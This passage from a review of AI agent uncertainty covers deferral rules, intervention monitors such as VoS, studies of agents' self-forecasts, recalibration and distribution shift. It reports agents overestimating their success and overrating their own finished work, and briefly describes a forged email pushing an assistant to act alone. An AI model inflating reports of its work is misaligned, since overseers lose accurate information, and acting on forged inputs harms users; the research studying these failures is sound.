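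The step counter had the advantage of being fitted to recorded outcomes, so Lin and colleagues also fitted a correction for the forecasts. The correction cut Llama's calibration error from 0.65 to almost zero, but only by replacing nearly every forecast with the average success rate, as in the constant model described earlier. Llama's AUROC rose only to 0.50.

The product of step confidences did better than the direct forecasts on ALFWorld, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.66. It falls at every step, so it may itself work largely as a step counter. On average, both models were underconfident about their individual actions, and became more so late in the run, even though their forecasts were far too optimistic about the task as a whole. These averages also hide overconfidence at the steps that matter most. At the first mistake of a run, the two models' average confidence in the action was 0.86 and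 0.84.

These results come from one way of asking for confidence, and the long runs used only small open models in a single simulation. Still, they are reason enough for other work to at least compare its scores with a baseline that uses only the step number. Zhao and colleagues, for example, did not make this comparison.

### Risk of failure and benefit of intervening

Even an agent that could forecast failure perfectly would need to consider how bad each failure would be before deciding whether to ask. Suppose the office assistant is 90% confident that it has found the right file and 90% confident that it has the right address for an email. Opening the wrong file loses 1 point, because the assistant can close it and open another. Sending a confidential email to the wrong person loses 50. Checking with the user loses 2 and prevents either mistake. On average, checking prevents a loss of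 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points for the file and 0.1 × 50 = 5 points for the email. Only the second is more than the 2 points that checking loses, so the assistant should check only the address, even though the two mistakes are equally likely.

Lin and colleagues, following work by Zhang and colleagues, call the relevant quantity the intervention advantage:

A(i) = E[U | intervention i now] − E[U | continue],

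where U is the value of the final outcome. In the example, the advantage of checking is 0.1 − 2 = −1.9 for the file and 5 − 2 = 3 for the email. The same comparison covers asking, abstaining, escalating and replanning. Chow's threshold is a special case in which the only intervention is to refuse at a fixed price, so its advantage always rises with the risk of error.

In a long task, the risk of failure can rise while the advantage of intervening falls. Before the assistant sends the email, the risk is 10% and checking the address is well worth it. If the email goes to the wrong person, the task has almost certainly failed, but checking can no longer prevent the harm. A rule that intervenes when the risk passes 50% would do nothing before the email is sent, when a warning could still help, and would interrupt the user only after it has gone to the wrong person.

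### Re-running agents with an intervention at each step

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, directly measured the benefit of intervening. They recorded 1,864 runs by two agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on ALFWorld, the online shop WebShop and AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. They then went back to each step of a run except the last, inserted a message before the agent's next action, let the agent continue to the end, and compared the final score with the original run's. This took about 82,000 re-runs.

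They tried four kinds of message:

- a reflection by the agent's own model on how its progress compares with the goal
- a critique by a checker that had inspected a copy of the environment
- the next action, chosen by a stronger model, as in ReDAct
- advice from the agent's own model, based on a list of mistakes it had made on other tasks

At each step, they also computed 14 measures of uncertainty from the model's token probabilities. On AppWorld, a classifier using all of them detected failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. That is good enough to be useful, but many of the runs it flagged would have succeeded, and interrupting a successful run can only lower its score. Intervening at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen.

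Uncertainty was a poor guide to where in a run to intervene. The measures best at detecting failing runs were not the best at finding steps where advice would help, and for Qwen the two rankings were negatively correlated (−0.41). The most consistent guide was the probability the model gave that its own action was right, which was among the weaker detectors of failure. Even for this measure, the typical correlation between uncertainty at a step and the benefit of advice there was only 0.15.

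Finding the agent's error did not show the best place to intervene either. In AppWorld runs that an intervention could save, the first step judged wrong usually came in the last third of the run, while the most helpful place to intervene was around the middle. Intervening at steps judged wrong helped less than intervening at steps judged right. The best place also depended on which of four kinds of message was used. There was some overlap in which runs each kind could save, but the rankings of steps within a run by how much intervening there helped had correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19 between kinds.

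Li and colleagues then trained a monitor called VoS, for "value of steering", which uses all 14 measures and the step number to predict the measured benefit of advice at each step. It intervenes only when the predicted benefit is above a threshold, which they set so that VoS would disturb no more than a chosen share of successful runs, between 5% and 30%. The table compares the average scores when VoS had to decide during the run with those of the best of five earlier rules that use uncertainty as a trigger.

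| Benchmark and agent | No intervention | Best earlier rule | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 71.2 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 70.1 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 70.1 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 66.0 | 65.6 |

VoS improved on doing nothing in every case, but its lead over the best earlier rule averaged only about one point, and the standard deviations were often larger than that. Its lead was clearer when the agent used it to choose the best step in a finished run and go back to that step, which raised Qwen's ALFWorld score to 78.4. An agent can do that only if all its actions are reversible.

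Some of the gain did not come from the advice, because an agent that restarts from the same step may do better by chance. After Li and colleagues subtracted the effect of re-running without a message, Gemma's gain on ALFWorld fell from 8.1 points to 4.9, and Qwen's gain of 1.1 on AppWorld disappeared. Qwen still gained 15.7 points on ALFWorld. But advising Qwen once in every ALFWorld run brought its score to 69.0, so choosing which runs to interrupt added little. On AppWorld, advising Qwen once in every run lowered its score by 9.9 points.

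To compare risk with benefit, they trained the same monitor to predict failure instead. With Gemma on AppWorld, when the monitor chose a step after the run had finished, the failure version scored 69.3, hardly better than doing nothing (69.0). The version trained on measured benefits scored 73.4. When the monitor chose during the run, the failure version scored 72.5 and the benefit version 73.6, a difference small enough to be chance. Predicting benefit instead of failure therefore helped most when the monitor could compare all the steps of a run.

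The monitor requires token probabilities, which developers often can't get from closed models. Stated confidence was a weak substitute, since it was at its maximum for 86% of Gemma's steps. A monitor that used only stated confidence achieved at most about a third of VoS's gain on AppWorld.

Developers also need to re-run each agent many times with each kind of intervention, which is practical only where they can reset the environment. For an agent that sends real emails, they would have to use a copy of the environment that doesn't deliver the messages. They would also have to decide how much harm a wrong email does, because the scores in these tests measure only how well the agent completed its task.

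## Whether agents can predict their own success

All the rules for deferral need a forecast of whether the agent will succeed, but the small open models tested on long runs forecast badly. Early results on plain questions were more encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Researchers later found that preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, made this calibration worse.

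Researchers have since moved from reading token probabilities to asking models to state their confidence as a number. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes the results as mixed. It reports that models' ratings of their own ability and of the effort a question takes predict correctness better than their stated confidence, especially for open models and harder tasks.

### From answers to tasks

A model's confidence in an answer may not carry over to a task, because a task's success also depends on what happens after the model starts. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, one computation produces both the answer and its probability, and no later event can make the answer wrong. But suppose a user asks the office assistant to move Friday's review to a time that suits everyone. The assistant may be almost certain which command moves a meeting. To predict whether it will succeed, it also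 has to predict what it will find in the other calendars and what mistakes it might make, such as missing that one person works in another time zone or responding badly if no slot is free.

The task may also be impossible for any agent. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a task can be done at all from whether a given agent can do it. In their baseline test on command-line tasks, the agent recognised the obstacle in 84.4% of cases, but in only 40.6% did it also act on that judgement and keep to it when challenged.

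### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared forecasts made at different stages of the same tasks. Three models attempted 100 random programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which required changing an average of 107 lines across four files. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it saw the task and the existing code. During the work, it read the record of the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished code changes. In one version of this review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The second agent could read files but not run the tests.

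| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All the forecasts in the table are far too high. Their Brier scores are also worse than a forecaster would get by always giving the model's average success rate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, that forecaster would score 0.23, while the agent scored 0.33 before the work, 0.40 after it and 0.31 after looking for bugs.

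The models mostly erred by overestimating their chances of success, which is the dangerous kind of error. Across all models and methods, 62% of forecasts for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of forecasts for successful tasks were below 0.3. This asymmetry largely reflects the high average forecasts, since a model that nearly always gives high forecasts will rarely give a low one for a task it completes.

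Asking several models for a second opinion would not have caught the failures. Before work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct.

The forecasts also distinguished poorly between successes and failures. The table gives the AUROC at each stage, with Kaddour and colleagues' 95% intervals.

| Model | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
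|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Only one of the seven intervals is entirely above 0.5. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the study has enough data to establish that the models are overconfident, but too little to show much about which forecasts rank tasks best.

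All three models ranked tasks by likelihood of success slightly better before the work than after an ordinary review, although the reviewer had more information. These differences could easily be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix required an exact setting name that it could not look up. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

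*rTaste* (2026) offers some support from another field. Six frontier models proposed small research experiments and forecast whether the results would pass a threshold. Models that did their own reading and searching did not forecast measurably better than the same models given only the original paper and the experiment descriptions, but each condition ran only once.

### Doubt in the middle of a task

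Escalation requires a warning while the agent is still working. Average confidence did fall during the runs:

| Model | At 25% of steps | At 50% | At 75% | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

But confidence fell about as much in the runs that succeeded as in those that failed, and the two averages stayed within 0.05 of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (0.46) than in failed ones (0.38). A rule that escalated after a large drop in confidence would have been about as likely to interrupt a successful run as a failing one. Gemini may be an exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the runs, but it had only 22 successes, which is too few to be sure.

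Claude's success rate was 27%, but its average forecast of success was 17% with three quarters of the steps done and 61% after an ordinary review of the finished patch. The forecast varied far more with when Claude was asked and how the request was worded than with whether it eventually succeeded.

### What looking for bugs changes

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered every model's average forecast and gave the best calibration in the study. Such an instruction can improve calibration by lowering every estimate equally, which brings the average closer to a low success rate without changing how the patches rank. It can also lower the estimates for failed patches more than those for good ones, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

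Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 0.11 on successful patches and 0.12 on failed ones, so it didn't help the model tell them apart. The other two models' estimates fell more for failures, by 0.18 compared with 0.05 for Gemini and by 0.16 compared with 0.08 for Claude. In one of these failures, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, after tracing the new field through the program and finding that a later function would drop it. The larger drops for failures suggest that the instruction helped these two models identify bad patches, but neither model's difference was statistically significant, and the review cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

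### Taking on work when failure costs money

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested older models on more tasks. In their first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chances on 1,140 short Python problems before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the problems better than chance. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, and their ranking appeared to improve too. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, so more capable models are not reliably better at predicting their own success. Several Llama and GPT models still ranked the problems better than most Claude models did.

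The second experiment tested whether experience helps. Each model was offered nine contracts, one at a time, which paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it learned the result before the next offer. Barkan and colleagues chose the problems so that each model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

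All the models stayed overconfident, even after failing about half of the contracts they accepted. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved greatly, but Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than all the Sonnets.

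The models that improved became only slightly better at ranking contracts, but they earned more because they became choosier. Suppose an agent gains $1 for each contract it completes and loses $1 for each it fails. It can complete 50 of 100 contracts, including 35 of the 50 it is most confident about. Accepting all 100 earns nothing, while accepting only those 50 earns 35 − 15 = $20. The agent could already rank the contracts this well, but it didn't use the ranking because it was overconfident.

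This test may overstate how well the models can predict their own success. The models were told explicitly in their instructions that accepting a contract and then failing it was a sign of overconfidence. The contracts also came from problems that either all or none of the original models could solve, and these are probably easier to tell apart than the problems in ordinary work.

Barkan and colleagues also found that each model's decisions closely followed a threshold on its own stated confidence, and they describe the decisions as approximately rational given the inflated estimates. This is compatible with the finding by Wang, Zhou and colleagues that models hardly respond to penalties for wrong answers. The contracts always had the same stakes, and a model can apply a threshold consistently but fail to adjust it when the penalty for errors rises. The models also wrote the estimate and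 the decision in the same reply, which may have made the two agree.

The third experiment had ten OpenAI and Claude models work through 499 longer programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and forecast their success after every tool call. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident. The Sonnets' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete and more slowly on those they failed, so their ability to rank likely successes above likely failures improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Most OpenAI models got somewhat better at this ranking. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

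Confidence rose during the Sonnets' runs in the study by Barkan and colleagues and fell during Opus 4.5's runs in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. Barkan and colleagues questioned the working agent, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent read the record and look for signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, and either difference could explain the contrast. A developer can't assume that a change in confidence during a run means the same thing in another system.

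### Newer models

More recent models do much more of the work unaided, but most still overrate how well they did it. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Agents could test their work on example cases but were scored on hidden ones. Each model then used the logs of its own runs to predict their scores.

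All 14 models overestimated their scores, by an average of 21 points out of 100. The ranges they gave should have contained the score 80% of the time but did so in only 55% of runs. In half of the runs, the agent had named a risk that its work would not generalise, yet the forecasts for those runs were just as inflated. In a follow-up test on two tasks, agents told to validate every change resubmitted their old work more often but scored no better, probably because their checks resembled the examples they already had.

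The same models were better at comparing their own attempts. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight gave 41% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have given. Within a run, an agent's last submission was on average less than two points below its best. Such comparisons can help an agent choose which version to deliver, but they don't show whether that version is good enough to deliver without review.

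*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found smaller errors in a strong model. It compared forecasts of success made before command-line tasks with the success rate over 32 attempts at each task.

| Model | Success, easier set | Forecast too high by | Success, harder set | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
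| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 is clearly the best calibrated of the three, but its Brier score on the easier set was 0.21, and always forecasting its average success rate would have scored 0.20 or better. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

In preliminary tests reported in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs and then rated their own work. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated theirs by an average of 20 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points, but its true scores averaged 96.8%, which left little room for overrating. On one program that went badly, both Opus 5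 and Sol gave themselves about 70, while the true scores were 7 and 14.5 respectively.

Agents' forecasts can be worse when they have less information. In *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), agents designed computer hardware and estimated its performance before a simulator measured it. The median error ranged from 81% to 99% across agents, and at most 22% of the measured results fell within the ranges the agents had given.

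### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration can remove a constant bias, and a deferral rule then works as intended if the agent is more likely to succeed when its forecasts are higher. The same correction may sometimes carry over to similar tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B, subtracting the 38-point bias measured on the easier tasks from its forecasts on the harder ones would have left an average error of only three points.

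A single correction can't fix a bias that varies by task. On two tasks in *OWE-Bench* that required models to work on unfamiliar machines or regions, agents forecast scores of 75 to 82 and got 24 to 33. Subtracting the overall bias of 21 points would still leave those forecasts nearly 30 points too high.

This kind of correction can't make forecasts separate success from failure if they didn't already. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which passes each forecast through an S-shaped curve with two fitted parameters, to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the original forecasts had an AUROC of only 0.58, so the corrected ones must mostly lie close to the overall success rate of 35%. As with the constant model, a threshold would then send almost every patch to a person or almost none.

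Sending every patch to a person is still better than trusting the models' raw forecasts. Suppose an error costs 3.3 times as much as a human review, so the rule is to accept a patch when its forecast chance of success is at least 0.7. Across the three models, 216 of the 300 patches failed. After the models did an ordinary review, 72% of their forecasts for failed patches were at or above 0.7, so the rule would accept about 156 bad patches, which would cost as much as 515 human reviews. When the models looked for bugs, the share fell to 45%, or about 97 patches, which would cost as much as 320 human reviews. In both cases, having a person check all 300 patches would cost less.

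Developers should therefore choose a confidence signal by how well it ranks successes above failures, then adjust its scores to match actual success rates. Taking the higher of GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts from before and after the work gave the best AUROC for that model, 0.68, but also the worst calibration error, 0.44. If the ranking held up on more tasks, the poor calibration would be the easier fault to fix. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) proposes a method that follows the same order. A probe on the agent's internal activations scores each run, and Platt scaling then turns the score into a probability.

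*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) distinguishes between knowing which tasks an agent will fail and knowing which attempts at the same task will fail. Before training, a Qwen2.5-7B model's forecasts had AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.58 in three simulated environments. Training improved the forecasts, mainly by helping the model recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one remained harder. Recognising hard tasks is enough for a rule that assigns work before the agent starts, but a rule for escalating halfway through needs to detect that the current attempt is going wrong. Without a signal for that, a developer can still use the agent's record to give people the kinds of task it usually fails.

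## When conditions change and confidence does not

A record of past results can correct an agent's confidence only while new tasks resemble the recorded ones. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a developer used to calibrate that confidence and the cases the agent now meets.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks a month. It acts alone on the 600 where its confidence is above the threshold and escalates the other 400. It gets 95% of the 600 right, so it makes 30 errors. Then conditions change, and its accuracy on those tasks falls to 70% while its confidence stays the same. It still acts on 600 tasks and escalates 400, but now it makes 180 errors.

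The escalation rate is 40% in both months, so it doesn't reveal the problem. The agent escalates only when its confidence is low, and this shift has left its confidence high. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the total monthly cost rises from the equivalent of 700 reviews to 2,200. Having a person review all 1,000 tasks would cost less than half as much.

Shifts in conditions do more harm when they lower accuracy much more than confidence. If confidence fell along with accuracy, the agent would escalate more often, and the extra work would alert people to the change.

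### The shifts agents meet

The office assistant's calibration may no longer hold if its developer calibrates it on calendar requests and later lets it make payments. Calibration can also fail when the tasks are familiar but their mixture changes. In an earlier example, the assistant's conformal sets contained the right option for 98% of calendar requests and 58% of payments, which gave 90% coverage when payments were a fifth of all requests. If payments grow to half, coverage falls to 78%, although the assistant handles each kind of request as well as before. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this kind of change in 100 environments with different mixtures. Standard conformal prediction missed its 95% coverage target in a significant number of them.

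Tasks can also become longer. If a robot's sets of options include the right one at every step in 90% of three-step tasks, and the steps are independent, they do so in only 81% of six-step tasks. Calibrating on short runs would have missed the overconfidence that Lin and colleagues found late in long runs.

Tools change too. If an update to the calendar software stops it from notifying attendees about cancellations, the assistant's usual command has a different effect, and the assistant can't tell this from the request. An update to the underlying model changes the confidence figures, so the old threshold may no longer be appropriate.

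Deliberately misleading inputs are harder to handle than accidental changes, because an attacker looks for cases where the agent is confident and wrong. A forged email saying that Sam has called off the three o'clock meeting could make the assistant more confident about cancelling it. An attacker who can try several versions needs only one that pushes the assistant's confidence above the threshold for acting alone, so the resulting errors occur in tasks that nobody reviews.

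An agent's own actions can cause a shift. After the assistant wrongly cancels the project review, the calendar and messages it faces are unlike those in its calibration record. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025), a paper on machines that move among others they can't control, notes that a machine's own policy can make its prediction errors differ from those in the calibration data. *When Environments Shift* (2026) offers a method for planning safely in changed surroundings, but leaves shifts caused by others' reactions to the robot for future work.

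All these changes break exchangeability, the assumption behind the conformal guarantee.

### The classic experiment

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on photographs with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table shows the expected calibration error on the distorted versions of CIFAR-10. The first and last columns of figures give the 25th and 75th percentiles across the tests.

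| Source of confidence | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain output probability | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling fitted on clean photographs | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Average of ten separately trained networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling helped, but its error still reached 0.18 or more in the worst quarter of the tests. Averaging the predictions of several networks held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit, but this takes too much computation for large language models.

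In a test on advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse when the researchers replaced some of the categories describing each case with random ones. The median calibration error was 0.097 without temperature scaling and 0.113 with it.

They also tried inputs that belonged to none of the classes a network had learned. Most networks trained on handwritten digits gave confident answers when shown images from a different collection. In another test, classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria were given a mix of sequences from those classes and 60 unfamiliar ones. An agent with a threshold of 0.9 would have acted on every answer with at least that much confidence, but fewer than 65% of those answers were right even with the best method.

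A shift in conditions can damage a model's ranking of cases by confidence as well as its calibration. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested selective classifiers on corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a different hospital system, and compared them with a perfect ranking. The gap widened as the shift grew. Raising the confidence threshold is then a poor remedy, because many errors have high confidence and stay above it.

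### Language models and agents

These classifiers are small and old, but newer work on language models finds similar failures. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes of a model's internal activations did well on familiar data and largely failed elsewhere. On long answers, every probe performed close to chance on unfamiliar data when the training labels came from an automatic score called AlignScore. The results were substantially better when a language model judged correctness in both training and testing, so a probe's apparent robustness depends partly on how correctness is judged.

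*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated confidence on maths problems in some languages and tested it in others. Its method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But as in the advertising test, a correction fitted to old data can be worse than none. A variant that relied on token probabilities did well on familiar data, but did worse than the raw probabilities when it was fitted to one set of maths problems and tested on another.

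Other methods reduce the problem without solving it. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to report confidence on maths problems and tested them on science and trivia questions. Calibration error was lower than with the comparison methods, but the models' confidence still deviated clearly from their accuracy. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), Mistral-7B was overconfident on unfamiliar data, and temperature scaling only partly corrected this.

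There is less evidence about agents. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines a situation close to a model update. Cao trained a separate program on recorded runs of several programming agents to predict whether a run would succeed, then applied it to agents left out of the training, using 4,989 runs by ten agents on SWE-bench Verified.

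For most agents, the change did little harm. The same program's calibration errors on two unfamiliar agents typically differed by only 0.02 for predictions of success and 0.04 for predictions of failure. But its confidence that GPT-5-mini would succeed was too high by a median of 0.14, and its confidence that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail was too high by 0.11. Both errors persisted when Cao changed the tasks and the training agents. They did not recur on TerminalBench, a second set of tasks, partly because the program's confidence in GPT-5-mini never reached the level needed to predict success there. These results are a reason to retest a threshold after every model update, although it may still hold.

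*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) comes closest to testing what happens when tools change, using a simulated credit-checking system. In 3,582 of 23,000 cases, data providers failed to supply the evidence needed, so the right response was to escalate. A version that ignored missing replies still decided 55% of these cases. Adding a layer that checks for such errors reduced the figure to 6.5%. However, the researchers had set the checker's success rates themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how well a real one would work.

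Results with robots are more hopeful. In *CoFineLLM* (2025), language-model planners kept to their 95% coverage level in environments with different objects, without recalibration, possibly because the types of mission stayed the same. *VLAConf* (2026) tested robots with changes in lighting, camera position and layout. Its confidence scores were still useful, but only after recalibration on each changed set of tasks, and even then a few attempts with high confidence scores failed.

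### Why deployment hides the problem

Recalibration requires labelled cases from the new conditions. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the developer can compare the agent's proposals with people's decisions on the 400 escalated tasks, but nobody checks the other 600. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, describe this as normal for a system that defers, since it may receive labels for the cases it hands over but never for those it decides alone.

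Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a defendant stays in jail until trial, nobody learns whether they would have returned to court after release. In medicine, the same problem is called "verification bias", and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces its study back to 1983. A diagnostic test can seem more or less accurate than it is if only selected patients then have the definitive examination.

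A developer can measure how often an agent's proposals are right on the tasks it escalates, but needs to know how often the agent is right when it acts alone. These two rates can change independently. Suppose the agent's proposals on escalated tasks are right 60% of the time from one month to the next, while its accuracy on the tasks it does alone falls from 95% to 70%. The record of escalated tasks looks stable, and recalibrating on it can't help because it contains no case where the agent's confidence was above the threshold for acting alone.

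Complaints fill part of the gap. If users report a third of the errors, the number of complaints rises from 10 to 60, which is a clear warning. But dividing 60 complaints by 600 tasks gives an error rate of 10%, when the true rate is 30%. Similarly, *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, counts only the failures that a screening step flags and a reviewer confirms, so its figure is a lower bound on the true rate.

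### Auditing a random sample

A developer can recover the missing estimate by having a person check a random sample of the tasks the agent did alone. If the reviewer checks 60 of the 600, the sample should contain about 3 errors at 95% accuracy and about 18 at 70%. Because the sample is a tenth of the tasks, finding 18 errors suggests about 180 in total. That estimate is rough, with a 95% interval for the error rate from about 19% to 41%.

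It is still good enough for an alarm. If the developer investigates whenever an audit finds at least eight errors, about 1% of months will produce a false alarm while accuracy is 95%. A fall to 70% would almost always trigger the alarm, but a fall to 90% would trigger it only about a quarter of the time.

The audit adds 60 reviews a month to the 400 escalations, which is 15% more work for people. If preventing one error is worth ten reviews, preventing the 150 extra errors a month is worth 1,500 reviews. Two years of audits take 1,440 reviews, so the audit is worth doing even if a shift this large happens only once in that time and the audit reveals it just one month sooner.

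Auditing for rare errors requires much larger samples. If all 60 audited tasks are correct, the true error rate could still be about 5%, and it takes about 300 correct tasks in a row to show that the rate is probably below 1%. If an action is irreversible and even a 1% error rate is too high, an audit cannot replace approval in advance. Checking tasks before the agent acts prevents the errors in the sample but delays those tasks, while checking afterwards may find an error too late to repair it.

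The sample also supplies labels for recalibration. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for models that can abstain, uses batches of labelled cases that may arrive after each change in conditions. It is designed to update the model only if doing so improves accuracy under the new conditions without reducing it under earlier ones.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector can flag inputs that differ from the calibration cases, so that the agent escalates them however confident it is. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests a continuous check that ranks each new case among the collected ones by how unusual it is. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a series of extreme ranks suggests that conditions have changed.

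A detector that checks only inputs is the easiest fix to run because it needs no labels. But it misses changes in what the right answer is. For example, if the company decides that deleting a meeting no longer frees the room, requests to the assistant look the same as before. The detector may also flag harmless differences, such as the new objects that did not disrupt the robot planners in *CoFineLLM*, and each false alarm gives people more work.

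### Reweighting old cases

If the developer knows how the inputs have changed, they can correct for it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced weighted conformal prediction, which gives each calibration case the weight

w(x) = (probability of x among new cases) / (probability of x among calibration cases).

Suppose the assistant has 100 calibration cases, 80 about the calendar and 20 about payments, but payments have since grown to half of all requests. Each calendar case gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each payment case gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The developer then computes the conformal cut-off from the weighted scores, which restores the 90% coverage for the new mixture.

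The correction reduces the amount of information in the sample, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another. A common estimate of the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 64 here, so the 100 weighted cases carry about as much information as 64 unweighted ones.

Weighting works only if the right answer to a given request has not changed and the ratio is known or estimated accurately, which is feasible for two categories but difficult for free text. It can't help with a kind of task missing from the calibration cases, because there are no cases to reweight.

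### A bound for other changes

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much coverage a conformal method can lose when the data are not exchangeable. For independent cases, the loss is at most

2 Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the developer fixes in advance for calibration case i, and dᵢ measures how far the distribution of that case is from that of the new one. This distance, called total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

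Suppose the assistant has 100 old cases at a distance of 0.4 and 100 recent ones at a distance of 0.02. With equal weights, coverage could fall 42 percentage points below a 90% target, so only 48% is guaranteed. If the developer gives the old cases no weight, the possible loss falls to 4 points and the guarantee rises to 86%, but it then rests on half as many cases. Discarding all the cases would reduce the loss to zero, but every set would then contain every option and the assistant would always ask.

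The bound needs no assumption about the kind of change, but nobody knows the distances in practice. Barber and colleagues argue that a rough idea of them is enough to choose sensible weights, for example by giving older cases steadily less weight when conditions drift slowly. On Australian electricity-use data, this kept coverage near 90% through a long period when the standard method fell well below that. But a developer still can't get a usable number from the bound without estimating the distances, and can't tell in advance whether coverage will be too low or too high. After a sudden change of tools, all the calibration cases predate the change, so no choice of weights helps until new cases arrive.

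### Adjusting after each outcome

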